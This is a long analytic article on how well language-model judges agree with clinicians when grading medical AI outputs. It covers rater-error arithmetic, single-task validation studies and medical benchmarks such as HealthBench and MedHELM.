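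A small panel can give a hundred texts three ratings each. But passing such a test shows only overall agreement, and if ten of the hundred texts are bad, the share of bad texts the judge catches remains as uncertain as before. The test also allows a wider margin when clinicians disagree more. If they agree at 0.90, the judge may lower agreement by 0.01, and if they agree at 0.30, by 0.07. That is reasonable when the task is a matter of taste, but it also means that careless clinicians make the test easier to pass. For a safety check, it seems better to start from the harm and ask how many additional missed errors a hospital would accept in return for the saving.

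### The ceiling that clinicians' mistakes impose

Suppose every answer is either acceptable or unacceptable, and each clinician labels it correctly 85% of the time, independently of the others. Two clinicians agree when both are right or both are wrong:

0.85² + 0.15² = 0.745

Suppose two clinicians each mark answers as acceptable or not, are right 85% of the time, and make mistakes independently. They would agree on 74.5% of answers. A perfect judge would agree with either clinician 85% of the time, and no judge can be expected to do better than that unless it shares the clinician's mistakes. A judge that agrees with one clinician on 80% of answers, and whose mistakes are also independent, would be right about 93% of the time.

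A majority of three clinicians is right when all three are right or exactly two are:

0.85³ + 3 × 0.85² × 0.15 = 0.939

The ceiling for a perfect judge therefore rises to 94%, and with five clinicians it rises to 97%.

These ceilings are much lower for finding bad answers. If 10 of 100 answers are unacceptable, a clinician who is right 85% of the time flags, on average, 8.5 of those 10 and also 13.5 of the 90 good ones, so most of the flags are mistakes. A perfect judge flags only the 10 bad answers, and therefore appears to miss most of the answers the clinician flagged.

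| | Raw agreement | Cohen's kappa | Share of the reference's flags matched |
|---|---|---|---|
| A second clinician against one clinician | 74.5% | 0.26 | 42% |
| A perfect judge against one clinician | 85% | 0.46 | 39% |
| A perfect judge against a majority of three | 94% | 0.72 | 63% |
| A perfect judge against a majority of five | 97% | 0.86 | 80% |

When one clinician's ratings are the reference, the perfect judge even appears slightly worse at finding bad answers than a second clinician does, because the second clinician will, by chance, wrongly flag some of the same good answers as the first. A catch rate of 40% might therefore come from a poor judge or a poor reference. Having the same clinician read another thousand answers would measure that rate more precisely, but would not show which explanation is right.

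The same arithmetic shows how a comparison can make a judge look better or worse than clinicians who are equally accurate. If the judge and each clinician are right 85% of the time, the judge agrees with the majority of three clinicians on 81% of answers, while two clinicians agree with each other on only 74.5%. Comparing these figures makes the judge look better. Comparing each clinician with the majority of a panel that includes them makes the judge look worse, because the clinician's own vote counts towards the majority and raises their agreement to 87%. A fair comparison leaves one clinician out of the panel and measures how often that clinician and the judge each agree with the majority of the others.

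The weakest assumption here is that the clinicians make errors independently. Clinicians who trained in the same system may share outdated beliefs, and one fluent but false sentence may fool all of them. If all three always made the same mistakes, they would agree on every answer, but their majority would still be right only 85% of the time, and adding clinicians would not help. So high agreement among clinicians is weaker evidence of a good reference than it appears.

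### How far clinicians disagree in practice

Bologna and colleagues tested whether the way clinicians are asked to rate an answer changes how well they agree with each other. They took 100 questions from real patients and three answers to each, one by a physician, one by GPT-4 and one by Meta's Llama 3.1. Three of the study's six physicians rated each answer. In some rounds they rated the whole answer, and in others they rated up to six of its sentences one at a time.

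The agreement figures use Randolph's kappa, which assumes that raters choosing at random would use each available label equally often. Like Gwet's AC1, it stays high when one label dominates. One sentence-level figure comes from scoring each sentence on three levels, and the other from scoring the answer as a single yes or no.

| | Whole answer | Sentence by sentence |
|---|---|---|
| Correctness | 0.74 | 0.90 or 0.88 |
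| Relevance | 0.71 | 0.32 or 0.29 |
| Mention of risks | 0.24 | 0.43 or 0.27 |

On a three-level scale, an agreement score of 0.74 means that two physicians gave the same rating about 83% of the time. Rating each sentence separately raised agreement on correctness, probably because a false claim usually sits in one sentence. It lowered agreement on relevance, which depends on how the sentence fits the question and the rest of the answer. Agreement on risks was poor either way, perhaps because physicians differ in which warnings they expect an answer to contain.

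The rating method also changed which answers scored best. When physicians rated whole answers, those written by a physician scored 0.78 for correctness, compared with 0.92 for GPT-4's and 0.93 for Llama's. In sentence-by-sentence ratings, the physician's answers scored 0.99, GPT-4's 0.98 and Llama's 0.93. Bologna and colleagues suspect that raters thought the models' answers were better because they were longer. If so, a judge that also favoured longer answers would score better when validated against the whole-answer ratings.

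The paper suggests saving time by rating only three of the six sentences in each answer, because the resulting scores correlated above 0.8 with scores from all six. A high correlation is expected, since the three sentences are part of the six. It would be about 0.7 even if the ratings of different sentences were unrelated. Three sentences may be enough to compare the average correctness of two systems, but they are not enough to assess safety, because a rater who reads half the sentences will miss a single dangerous one half the time.

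Experts disagreed far more in the summary study by Chen and colleagues. Four medical experts compared 246 pairs of summaries, one by Llama 2 and one by GPT-3.5, and chose the better one or called a tie. All four agreed on 19.2% of the pairs, and at least three agreed on 54%. If they had chosen at random, all four would have agreed on 4% and at least three on 33%. The average Cohen's kappa between two experts ranged from 0.04 to 0.24 across the five data sets, and some pairs of experts agreed less often than expected by chance.

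Choosing between two decent summaries is harder than spotting a false statement, and the experts had only a written guideline with four broad criteria: coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Still, such ratings are a poor basis for validating any judge. Omar and colleagues recommend their replacement test only where human agreement is at least 0.2, because below that there is too little shared opinion for a judge to match. Their threshold applies to a different coefficient, but four of the five data sets would fall below it on the experts' average kappas.

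### Which clinicians count as the reference

When experts disagree this much, the result depends largely on the choice of reference. Chen and colleagues used GPT-4 as the judge and compared its choices with those of the same four experts in several ways.

| Reference | GPT-4's raw agreement |
|---|---|
| At least one of the four experts | 83% |
| Majority of the four | 51% |
| Majority of three, leaving out each expert in turn | 47% |
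| One expert | 37% to 51%, depending on the expert |

Li and colleagues, in their review of 134 studies, cite the drop in GPT-4's agreement from 0.83 to 0.51 as a sign of how much apparent reliability depends on the reference. Most of that drop would occur even with a judge that picked the first summary, the second or a tie at random. Where all four experts agree, such a judge would match them a third of the time. On the other pairs, the experts chose at least two of the three labels, so it would match at least one expert at least two-thirds of the time. Overall, it would match at least one expert on 60% of the pairs or more, but the majority on only 33%. Its agreement would therefore fall by at least 27 points when the reference changed from at least one expert to the majority, compared with 32 points for GPT-4.

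Chen and colleagues regard the 83% as evidence that GPT-4 captures the range of expert opinion. The comparison with a random judge shows why that reading is generous. Their breakdown of the remaining 42 pairs, where GPT-4 matched no expert, is more informative. In 35 of them, GPT-4 called a tie and no expert did. It preferred a summary that no expert preferred in only 7 of the 246 pairs, but that is not a demanding standard when the experts disagree so often.

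The comparison that leaves out one expert at a time is the fairest of the four. On average, the left-out expert agreed with the majority of the other three on 45.1% of the pairs, and GPT-4 did so on 46.95%. (A caption in the paper gives the experts 47.38%, which would put them ahead, but the four results below it average 45.1%.) Both figures have reported intervals of about 14 points either side. The result is consistent with GPT-4 being as good a judge as the experts, but it does not establish equivalence. Even equivalence would be a low standard, because the experts agreed with the majority of their colleagues less than half the time.

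Measured agreement also depends on who sits on the panel. On the three data sets with shorter texts, two people without medical training made joint choices as well. GPT-4 agreed with them on 64% of the pairs and with the experts on 51%, so a developer who hired laypeople to save money would have overestimated its agreement with experts. The experts and the laypeople agreed on 38%. According to Chen and colleagues, GPT-4 and the laypeople often preferred the summary with more detail or smoother wording, while the experts cared more about clinical accuracy.

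### Mistakes and legitimate differences

Whether a low ceiling on agreement can be raised depends on why clinicians disagree. Sometimes one of them is wrong. In *Large language models approach clinician performance in ESC cardiovascular risk stratification*, Ferreira Santos, de Brito Duarte and colleagues (2026) asked eight clinicians to sort 30 invented patients into three categories of cardiovascular risk. European guidelines largely determine the correct category. A formula converts age, sex, smoking, blood pressure and cholesterol into a ten-year risk, and certain conditions, such as existing heart disease, place a patient in a category directly. If two clinicians choose different categories, at least one has normally made a mistake.

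Three senior cardiologists produced the reference for 30 patients. They initially disagreed on only 3 and settled those by discussion. Agreement between this reference and each of eight other clinicians, measured by weighted kappa, ranged from 0.15 to 0.93. The eight clinicians' agreement with one another was 0.44 on AC2. A developer who checked a judge against only one of them could have found it very poor or excellent, depending on which clinician was available.

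Collecting more votes is an inefficient way to reduce this kind of disagreement. Ferreira Santos and colleagues also had language models sort the patients by risk, and the models extracted the patients' data almost perfectly but often got the risk wrong. When the researchers put the extracted data into the formula itself, the models' agreement with the reference rose to between 0.85 and 0.90 for the patients the formula applied to. A calculator would presumably help clinicians too. For grading tasks, the equivalent is to give the panel the guideline, the patient's record and time to check them.

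When clinicians disagree with their own earlier ratings, that is another sign of error. Bologna and colleagues had their six physicians rate six answers again at the end of the study. When rating whole answers, the physicians gave the same verdict on correctness 97% of the time, but the same verdict on whether the answer mentioned the risks only 47% of the time. Six answers are far too few for firm conclusions, but if physicians contradict themselves that often, much of the disagreement between them cannot reflect settled professional views.

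*Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) is the largest attempt to explain disagreement between physicians. It analysed 60,896 verdicts by 186 physicians on whether answers met HealthBench criteria. The physicians split on 22.5% of cases. Differences in strictness between physicians accounted for only 2.4% of the variation in verdicts, and differences between criteria for 15.8%. Removing the votes of the seven most unusual physicians lowered the rate of disagreement by 0.06 percentage points, so a developer cannot fix the reference labels by dismissing a few harsh or lenient graders.

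The remaining 81.8% is specific to the individual case. It must include real differences in quality as well as noise, since some answers meet a criterion and others do not, but Borgohain and Mariathas treat it all as noise. The more useful result is that graders disagreed on 28.0% of the cases where a separate group of physicians had judged the patient's question ambiguous or lacking in information. They disagreed on 13.4% of cases where the medicine itself was uncertain, almost the same as the 13.2% for questions with no uncertainty.

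This is surprising if one expects doctors to disagree most where the evidence is unsettled. Perhaps they can agree that the evidence is unsettled and that a good answer should admit it, but each imagines a different patient when facts are missing. Developers could reduce this disagreement by adding detail to test cases, but real patients will still leave things out. The gain would also be limited, since missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data cannot show how much of the rest came from individual physicians grading inconsistently. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study in which pathologists who had found atypia, a borderline abnormality, in a breast biopsy found it again only 53% of the time when they re-examined the same biopsy.

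The disagreement that remains after removing mistakes, inconsistency and missing facts is legitimate. For example, one clinician might want every answer about a new headache to list the warning signs of a bleed, while another thinks a long list frightens patients and buries the advice they need. More reading time would not resolve their disagreement. Borgohain and Mariathas object to reducing such ratings to one "correct" label, because a judge that agrees with a reasonable minority then counts as wrong, just like one that misread the text. They would keep all the ratings and report results separately for cases where physicians agreed and cases where they disagreed.

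In *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems in the Absence of Gold Labels*, Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025) distinguish three sources of variation in ratings: real differences of interpretation, lapses of attention, and the questionnaire itself. A rater who finds both "yes" and "no" defensible usually has to pick one. Suppose three of ten clinicians consider an answer clearly acceptable, while the other seven think either verdict is reasonable and choose "unacceptable" to be cautious. The majority label is then "unacceptable", and a judge that passes the answer counts as wrong, even though all ten clinicians would accept its verdict.

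Their remedy is to let raters mark every verdict they consider reasonable. In a test on offensive online comments, they compared five commercial models as judges. The judge selected by standard validation performed 34% worse than the one selected by accounting for this ambiguity. That figure is not a reliable estimate for medicine, where a guideline or a record can settle more of the questions. But the same problem would arise wherever clinicians must choose between two defensible grades, and adding one option to the form takes little effort.

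Even when clinicians disagree about an answer, a hospital must either release it or withhold it. Crediting a judge for matching any clinician also risks making bad judges look good, since almost any verdict on a divisive question will match someone's. The reference should therefore depend on the decision being made. For tone or length, the spread of clinicians' ratings is a sensible reference, and a judge does well if its rating falls within that spread. A wrong dose can be identified from the record or the formulary, so clinicians do not need to vote on it.

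Possible harm is harder for a panel to establish, because one clinician may correctly notice a dangerous interaction that the other two miss. If each clinician is right 85% of the time, as assumed here, three clinicians voting by majority would pass 6% of the bad answers. If a single objection were enough to flag an answer, they would pass only 0.3% of the bad answers but would also flag 39% of the good ones. The panel would then have to discuss about 45 of every 100 answers before its judgments could serve as a reference.

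## Studies that validated a judge on one clinical task

The most favourable results for LLM judges come from studies of a single, well-defined task, such as checking whether an AI's advice matches a specialist's. In several of these studies, the judge agreed with clinicians about as well as the clinicians agreed with each other. How far these results apply to other uses depends on what the task required of the judge and how many bad texts the sample contained.

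### Summaries of patients' records

Croxford and colleagues tested their judge on summaries that prepare a doctor for a patient's visit. GPT-4o and two smaller open models had written 200 summaries, each covering three to five earlier visits, from notes at the University of Wisconsin's hospitals. Seven physicians had graded them with the PDSQI-9. The researchers used 160 to develop prompts and train models, and kept 40 for the final test. OpenAI's o3-mini, with five graded examples in its prompt, did best, with an ICC of 0.818 (95% interval 0.77 to 0.85).

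That interval looks too narrow for 40 summaries. Its width matches a calculation that treats all 320 or so scores, eight per summary, as independent. With one observation per summary, an ICC of the same size would have an interval of about 0.66 to 0.90. Pooling the attributes may also overstate the judge's agreement with physicians. If nearly all summaries are easy to understand and few are succinct, a judge that always gives high marks for clarity and low marks for succinctness will agree fairly well with physicians, even if it can't tell a good summary from a bad one.

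The judge was also slightly lenient, with scores that usually equalled the physicians' or were one point higher. The consistency version of the ICC used here does not measure this leniency.

The same judge reached 0.710 on a second task, in which models listed a patient's active problems from a progress note. The 31 test summaries came from MIMIC-III, a research database of intensive-care records, and the judge also received the correct diagnoses. The method therefore seems to transfer to another kind of summary, though with a lower score. It does not work with every model. On the first task, with the same notes and rubric as o3-mini, GPT-4o reached 0.730, Meta's small Llama 3.1 8B reached 0.332 and Microsoft's Phi 3.5 MoE reached 0.186. Training on the physicians' ratings raised Llama's score to 0.560, still below what GPT-4o reached without that training.

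*MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* used a jury of ten language-model judges to check whether summaries mentioned key facts, which is easier to settle than how well a summary is organised. The jury agreed with the majority of seven physicians at a kappa of 0.81 (interval 0.66 to 0.92) for one summarising system and 0.75 (0.59 to 0.88) for another. A single physician reached 0.67 (0.49 to 0.83) on the first system's summaries. Both the jury and a cheaper one of three models passed a non-inferiority test against a single physician. The intervals overlap too much to show that ten judges are better than one physician.

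*Evaluating Medical Text Summaries Using Automatic Evaluation Metrics and LLM-as-a-Judge Approach* (Vasilev, Raznitsyna and colleagues, 2025) reported a much less favourable result on medical summaries. The similarity measure BERTScore correlated significantly better with the experts' scores than the LLM judges did. The judges detected serious shortcomings but often scored them under the wrong criterion. For example, if a judge lowers the relevance score because a diagnosis is missing, the fault is real, but the relevance score will no longer track the experts'.

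Vasilev and colleagues suggest that the correlations were low partly because most of the summaries were good. Experts gave nearly all of them high marks for grammar and coherence, so there was little variation for a judge to match. This effect can be large. Suppose the experts and the judge each misjudge a text by about 0.7 points, independently of each other. If the true quality of the texts varies with a standard deviation of 1 point, their scores will correlate at 0.67. If it varies by only 0.3 points, the correlation drops to 0.16, even though both are as accurate as before. But the lack of variation does not explain why BERTScore did better on the same summaries. The result is also not a complete outlier, since the jury in MedHELM agreed with clinicians only slightly better than BERTScore did.

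Other judges of clinical notes have done better. In *Beyond the Individual* (2026), licensed physicians scored 150 clinical intake notes written by three models, and their scores correlated with the judge's at 0.66 to 0.86, depending on the rubric. Croxford and colleagues attribute much of their judge's success to a precise rubric. They warn, for instance, against naming a criterion "Implausible" if a score of 5 means the text is highly plausible. Clearer criteria could explain why their judge did better than those of Vasilev and colleagues, but the two studies also used different texts and experts, so the comparison cannot isolate the rubric's effect.

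### Answers to doctors and patients

In an electronic consultation, or eConsult, a doctor sends a written question to a specialist, who answers from the patient's record without seeing the patient. In *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Model Response Concordance with Human Specialist Responses*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) had GPT-4.1 answer 40 eConsult questions from Stanford Health Care. Three internal medicine physicians decided whether each AI answer agreed in substance with the specialist's. By majority vote, 20 of the 40 did.

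DeepSeek R1, the best of four judges, agreed with the physicians' majority verdict at a kappa of 0.75 (interval 0.47 to 0.90). Since the physicians accepted 20 answers and rejected 20, that means the same verdict on 35 of the 40. Gemini 2.5 Pro, with a kappa of 0.70, matched the majority on 34. DeepSeek's reported F1 score of 0.89 fits 35 correct verdicts only if all five mistakes were of the same kind. If "agrees with the specialist" was the positive label, as on the physicians' form, DeepSeek would have accepted five of the 20 answers that the physicians rejected and caught the other 75% (interval 53% to 89%).

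Wu and colleagues compare the judge's 0.75 with the physicians' agreement with the majority, which was 0.69 for two of them and 0.90 for the third. That comparison favours the physicians, because their own votes count towards the majority. The judge, DeepSeek, does better in one-to-one comparisons. It agreed with the three physicians at 0.65, 0.61 and 0.55, while pairs of physicians agreed at 0.59, 0.57 and 0.34. Some of that advantage may be luck, because the researchers identified the best of four judges on the same 40 cases.

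The study also tested a method modelled on VeriFact, a system that splits a clinical text into single claims and checks each one. The method checked claims against the specialist's answer and gave 28 correct verdicts out of 40, with a kappa of only 0.40. An AI answer contained about 25 claims on average, of which the specialist's answer supported 41% and did not address 49%. The physicians said that their verdict usually depended on one or two claims, such as whether to start a drug, whereas the method gave every claim equal weight. VeriFact was originally meant to check statements against a patient's record, which covers far more of what a summary might contain than a specialist's short reply covers of a long AI answer, so this result does not count against that use.

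Wu and colleagues point out that agreeing with the specialist is not the same as being right. An AI answer that corrected the specialist's mistake would count as a disagreement. The physicians did at least agree to some extent on whether an AI answer matched the specialist's. When they were asked which of two concordant answers they preferred, one physician chose the AI's 82% of the time and another 12.5% of the time. The three physicians' overall agreement on preference was slightly worse than chance, so no judge could have matched all of them.

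The Mayo Clinic's judge was tested on a much larger sample. Collaco and colleagues report a kappa of 0.852 (interval 0.823 to 0.882) across their four classes. AIVA's overall accuracy was 71.1% by the judge's ratings and 72.2% by the physicians'. These figures are close partly because the judge's errors offset each other. It flagged 50 answers that the physicians had accepted and passed 35 that they had rejected.

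Collaco and colleagues reviewed the causes of the 50 false alarms. In half of them, the judge had flagged the answer as too vague, such as about timing or technique. In ten, it had flagged AIVA for sending the patient to emergency services for something less urgent, or without addressing the question. So the judge was often just stricter than the physicians. The 35 missed errors matter more to a hospital considering the judge as a safety check, but the researchers did not review them in the same way. Thirty were faulty replies to questions within AIVA's remit and five were replies where it should have declined. The paper does not show how many could have hurt someone.

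The intervals are also somewhat too narrow because the 1,285 exchanges came from only 112 patients, and questions from one patient tend to concern the same operation. If exchanges from the same patient had a correlation of just 0.1, the sample would hold about as much information as 630 independent exchanges.

### Diagnoses

Rouillard, Mundia and colleagues (2026), in *Can LLMs Accurately Score Medical Diagnoses and Clinical Reasoning?*, tested a jury of three language models on 300 cases from public hospitals in South Africa. For each case, a panel of two physicians agreed on their own diagnosis, then scored an AI's diagnosis against it. They gave separate scores from 1 to 5 for the diagnosis, the differential diagnosis (the list of alternatives a doctor should consider), the reasoning, and the patient's safety if treated accordingly. They also scored 30 diagnoses by ward doctors, for a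 total of 330. The jury's score was the average of the scores from Claude Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3, which were each given the panel's diagnosis and reasoning as the correct answer.

The jury's average scores were 0.9 to 1.3 points lower than the panels', depending on the criterion. The researchers corrected this with isotonic regression, which replaces each score a model gives with the physicians' average score for the same diagnoses, adjusted so that the correction never reverses the order of two scores. For example, if the physicians gave an average of 3.4 to the diagnoses that a model scored 2, every 2 from that model becomes 3.4. The researchers tested the correction on cases they had not used to fit it. For comparison, a second set of panels rescored 30 of the diagnoses. The table gives each scorer's agreement with the first panels, as weighted kappa.

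| | Jury, uncorrected | Jury, corrected | Second panels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis | 0.44 | 0.54 | 0.41 |
| Differential diagnosis | 0.22 | 0.39 | 0.15 |
| Reasoning | 0.40 | 0.50 | 0.31 |
| Safety | 0.33 | 0.36 | 0.32 |

The correction removed the average gap but helped least with safety. It adjusts the scores without changing their order, so if the jury rated a dangerous diagnosis above a harmless one, the dangerous one still scores higher. The rank correlation for safety was 0.52 before the correction and 0.51 after.

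Rouillard and colleagues conclude that the corrected jury matches or outperforms the second panels. The evidence for this is weak because it comes from only 30 diagnoses, and the interval for the second panels' kappa on safety runs from just below zero to 0.63. The second panels also had less information than the first. Like the jury, they saw the two diagnoses and the first panel's reasoning but not the full case. This makes the comparison with the jury fair, but physicians who had all read the case might have agreed more closely.

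The study included an unusually large number of dangerous diagnoses. The reported percentages imply that the panels gave 95 diagnoses a safety score of 1 or 2. The jury scored four of these (4.2%) at least three points higher than the panels did. The rate for the second panels was 16.7%, but that represents only one or two diagnoses. The 4.2% can leave out dangerous diagnoses that the jury missed, such as one that the panel scored 2 and the jury scored 4. The jury's uncorrected scores, which were used here, were also rarely high, so it was unlikely to overrate a diagnosis by three points or more.

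Using a jury of three models instead of a single model gave little protection against these mistakes. At least one model made such a mistake on eight diagnoses, and at least two did on five of those eight. In one case, a stroke, the panel's concern depended on the patient's age, which the jury did not have. In another, the jury was right, because the AI had given the tuberculosis diagnosis that the panel said was missing.

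Shared mistakes are a particular concern for the Mayo judge, because it runs on the same model that wrote AIVA's answers. Rouillard and colleagues found almost no favouritism in their jury, whose members scored diagnoses from their own company's models at most 0.04 points higher on average. But a judge without this favouritism can still miss an error that it would have made itself.

Lopez, Everett and colleagues (2026) used judges for a simpler task in *Clinician input steers AI toward accurate and harmful recommendations*. They showed models 61 published hospital cases along with a clinician's sound or misleading ideas. Judges running on GPT-5.1 then extracted the diagnoses from the replies, noted where the correct one ranked, and determined whether the model had repeated the clinician's suggestions or changed its diagnosis. One clinician checked the judges, and each judge had a precision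 of at least 0.95 and a recall of at least 0.96.

Relying on one clinician is less of a problem here than when grading quality, because the answer is in the text. The researchers used clinicians instead of a judge to rate how much harm a bad suggestion could do. Two of them rated the same 114 suggestions and agreed on 78% (kappa 0.72).

Even a judge this accurate can make enough errors to distort the measurement of a small effect. Misleading ideas from the clinician lowered the share of replies containing the correct diagnosis by 5.4 percentage points on average, not much more than the judges' possible error rate. The comparison would be largely unaffected if the judges made mistakes equally often with and without the misleading ideas, but their overall accuracy does not show whether they did.

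Judges can be much less reliable when they assess the reasoning itself. In *CLExEval* (2026), GPT-4o-mini passed nearly half of the outputs that human reviewers had agreed were failures, and every other judge passed more. A specialised medical model passed the most, which shows that medical training doesn't remove the need to test a model as a judge. GPT-4o-mini is a small model from 2024, so better judges may well catch more failures.

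### What the successful judges had in common

The table lists the main favourable results. The judges date from 2024 and 2025, although the newest of the studies appeared in autumn 2026.

| Study | What the judge decided | Clinician reference | Judge | Agreement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croxford and colleagues | Quality of 40 record summaries | Median of seven physicians | o3-mini (January 2025) | ICC 0.818 |
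| *MedFactEval and MedAgentBrief* | Whether summaries contain key facts | Majority of seven physicians | Ten models, including DeepSeek R1 | Kappa 0.81 and 0.75 |
| Wu and colleagues | Whether 40 AI answers match a specialist's | Majority of three physicians | DeepSeek R1 (January 2025) | Kappa 0.75 |
| Collaco and colleagues | Class of 1,285 replies to patients | Consensus of two physicians, with a third if needed | Gemini 2.5 Flash (2025) | Kappa 0.852 |
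| Rouillard and colleagues | Quality of 330 diagnoses | Panels of two physicians | Opus 4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 (2025) | Weighted kappa 0.36 to 0.54 |
| Lopez and colleagues | What a reply contains | One clinician | GPT-5.1 (November 2025) | Precision at least 0.95 |

In all of these studies, the task was narrow and the criteria were explicit. The judges assessed a specified kind of text and chose from a limited set of verdicts, and most could check the text against the patient's notes, approved guidance or a physician's own answer. In the eConsult and diagnosis studies, the judges mainly compared an AI's answer with one that physicians had already written, so they had the same advantage as a judge with a case-specific rubric.

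Needing a physician's answer also limits how much clinician time the judge saves. Rouillard and colleagues needed two physicians to diagnose every case before the jury could score anything. This was worthwhile because many models diagnosed the same patients, so 300 sets of physicians' diagnoses let the jury score over 3,000 others. A hospital checking an AI's advice about a new patient does not have a reference diagnosis.

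The researchers tested one way around this. They had the jury score AI diagnoses using the ward doctors' diagnoses as the correct answer, then sent cases to the expert panels. The lower the jury's safety score, the more likely the panel was to disagree with the ward doctors. A low score therefore meant that either the AI or the ward doctors might be wrong. This is useful for choosing which cases an expert should review, but it does not show who made the mistake.

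Narrow tasks, explicit criteria and a reference seem to be necessary but not sufficient. The judges that Vasilev and colleagues tested had explicit criteria and still mixed them up, and the weaker models in the Wisconsin study failed with the same material that o3-mini used.

### Other hospitals, rare errors and newer models

Each result applies to a particular combination of judge, prompt and reference, so a hospital that changes any of them is using a system the study did not test. The Mayo study covered one chatbot at two sites of one health system, and the eConsults also came from a single health system. Croxford and colleagues excluded psychiatry notes and say that using their judge for medical question answering would require separate validation.

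These studies also don't show how well a judge would work in another language. *Key aspects of fine-tuning and applying LLM-as-a-judge for clinical data summaries* describes one option, which is to train a judge for local records, in this case Russian-language summaries that prepare radiologists to report abdominal CT scans. The Wisconsin results suggest that such training helps weak models most. Training raised Llama's ICC from 0.332 to 0.560, but raised that of Mixtral 8×22B, a larger open model, only from 0.733 to 0.746.

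The biggest gap is in evidence on rare harmful errors. In *MedCaseAgent*, five clinical experts each reviewed six of ten case reports, and the judge agreed with them on hallucinations (invented content) in all 30 assessments. But every rating was the same, so kappa is undefined. If the reports contained no hallucinations, a judge that passed every report without reading it would have agreed just as often. Even the Mayo study, with 357 incorrect replies, had only 33 where AIVA should have declined to answer. The judge recognised 28 of those 33 (85%, interval 73% to 97%).

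A sample with many bad texts would help, and researchers can assemble one. In the diagnosis study, more than half of the cases went to the expert panels because AI models' diagnoses had scored badly against the ward's. But errors are more common in such a sample than in practice, so a smaller proportion of flags would be correct on the ward.

Newer judges will probably do better, but the older results cannot show by how much. GPT-4o was the most common judge in the review by Li and colleagues, appearing in 34 of the 134 studies, but it did much worse than o3-mini in the Wisconsin study. *Does Multi-Agent Collaboration Reduce Hallucination in Clinical Tasks?* (2026) used a more recent judge, Google's open model Gemma 4 31B, to check the claims in models' explanations against the supplied references and a collection of about 347,000 medical passages. The judge agreed with human annotators about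 as well as they agreed with each other on all three measures of hallucination, and better on two. This is encouraging for claim checking with a current model, but the study did not repeat any of the earlier tests.

Rerunning the Wisconsin test with a newer judge would cost only about $14, but the old prompt may not suit the new model. The same five examples slightly improved o3-mini's ICC but lowered GPT-4o's from 0.730 to 0.698.

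A rerun would also not test the judge on the mistakes of newer summarizing systems. Some of the Wisconsin summaries came from Llama 3 8B, a small model from 2024. A current system would probably make fewer and less obvious mistakes, which a judge might miss even if it can spot a weak model's errors.

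## Medical benchmarks that checked their own automatic graders

A medical benchmark is a fixed set of test cases for comparing AI models. ClinConsensus has 2,500 cases with 30 criteria each, so grading 11 models once takes 825,000 verdicts. As in the single-task studies, physicians grade only a sample. If the judge agrees with them about as well as they agree with each other, developers usually conclude that it can be trusted to rank models.

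That conclusion depends on the judge's individual verdicts being as good as a physician's and on those verdicts adding up to the right ranking, and either can be true without the other.

### How verdicts become a leaderboard

HealthBench, which OpenAI released in 2025, became the model for most later benchmarks. Its developers worked with 262 physicians, according to the scoping review by Li and colleagues. Each conversation ends with a user's message, and the model under test writes the reply. The automatic grader is given the conversation, the reply and one grading criterion at a time. Each criterion carries points, positive for something the reply should contain and negative for an error or a risk. A reply's score is the points it earns divided by the most it could earn, and a model's score is the average over all conversations.

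Suppose a question about chest pain has three desirable criteria, worth 9, 5 and 3 points, and one dangerous error worth −8. A reply that meets the 9-point and 3-point criteria and avoids the error scores 12 out of 17, or 71%. If the grader wrongly marks the error as present, the score falls to 4 out of 17, or 24%. Macro-F1, the usual measure for checking these graders, gives that mistake the same weight as one about a 1-point criterion.

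Graders can also misapply negative criteria, which describe faults. The correct answer is "met" when a reply contains the fault and "not met" when it doesn't. OpenAI's grading instructions include two worked examples of this, presumably because a grader that judged only whether the reply was good would penalize good replies instead of bad ones.

A grader that applies a criterion correctly still gives the wrong score if the criterion is wrong. When Hisada and colleagues adapted HealthBench cases for Japan, over a third of the problems they corrected during quality control came from the original criteria. One criterion took away 8 points for telling a caller to follow the emergency dispatcher's instructions. Another gave 10 points for stating that a herbal mix cannot definitely cure migraines, but described that correct statement as incorrect. In a case about an antidepressant and breastfeeding,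 a reply could gain 7 points and lose 10 for the same advice about skipping or splitting a dose, because the rubric combined criteria from several physicians. The 79 cases are not a random sample of HealthBench, so they can't be used to estimate how common such defects are. Checking the grader against physicians would not reveal these defects, since both may apply a faulty criterion as written.

In *MedHELM*, Bedi and colleagues use a jury of GPT-4o, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Llama 3.3 70B to grade 13 of the suite's 35 benchmarks against one general rubric. All three jurors are among the nine models that MedHELM ranks, so each supplies a third of its own grade on those benchmarks. Grading can also cost far more than answering. By the researchers' upper-bound estimate, running Gemini 2.0 Flash on the whole suite cost $43, and the jury's grading cost another $772.

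### What "as good as a physician" means

On HealthBench, Li and colleagues report a macro-F1 of 0.572 to 0.706 between language models and physicians, compared with 0.569 to 0.730 between physicians. If about half of the criteria are met and mistakes go equally in both directions, macro-F1 equals raw agreement, and guessing scores 0.50. Two graders would then agree on about seven criteria in ten at the top of these ranges, and only a little more often than by guessing at the bottom. The models do about as well as physicians partly because physicians agree so little with each other.

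In MedHELM, the jury's ICC with clinicians was 0.47 (interval 0.10 to 0.69), and the clinicians' average ICC with each other was 0.43 (0.30 to 0.59). Both figures are for an average of two raters, and the clinicians' figure corresponds to about 0.27 for single raters. If scores are roughly bell-shaped, two clinicians would put a pair of texts in the same order about 59% of the time, and the jury and the clinicians' average would agree on the order about 60% of the time, compared with 50% by chance.

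Bedi and colleagues conclude that the jury agrees with clinicians more than clinicians agree with each other. However, they compared the jury with the average rating of at least two clinicians, which is steadier than one clinician's rating, while they compared each clinician with only one other at a time. If two clinicians agree at 0.43, a third should reach about 0.50 against their average. The jury scored slightly below that, but 56 texts are too few to tell whether it is worse than a clinician.

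The overall figure also combines different results for two kinds of text. On 25 answers to patients' questions, the jury reached 0.63 and the clinicians 0.52. On 31 clinical notes, the jury reached 0.31 and the clinicians 0.46. There are no clinician ratings to check the jury's grades against on the other 11 benchmarks, which include tasks unlike either of these.

A judge that is no better than one of these clinicians is unreliable for deciding whether a particular text is good. It may still be useful for comparing systems over thousands of texts, because random mistakes average out.

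### Later checks and the comparisons they used

The Japanese benchmark JHealthBench-L shows how much the choice of comparison matters. Two physicians per case decided whether an AI's reply met each criterion, and they agreed on 75.6% of the 911 criteria that were worded the same for both, with a kappa of 0.51. Hisada and colleagues then compared nine graders with the final labels for 997 criteria. The graders' macro-F1 ranged from 0.795 to 0.851, all above the physicians' 0.756.

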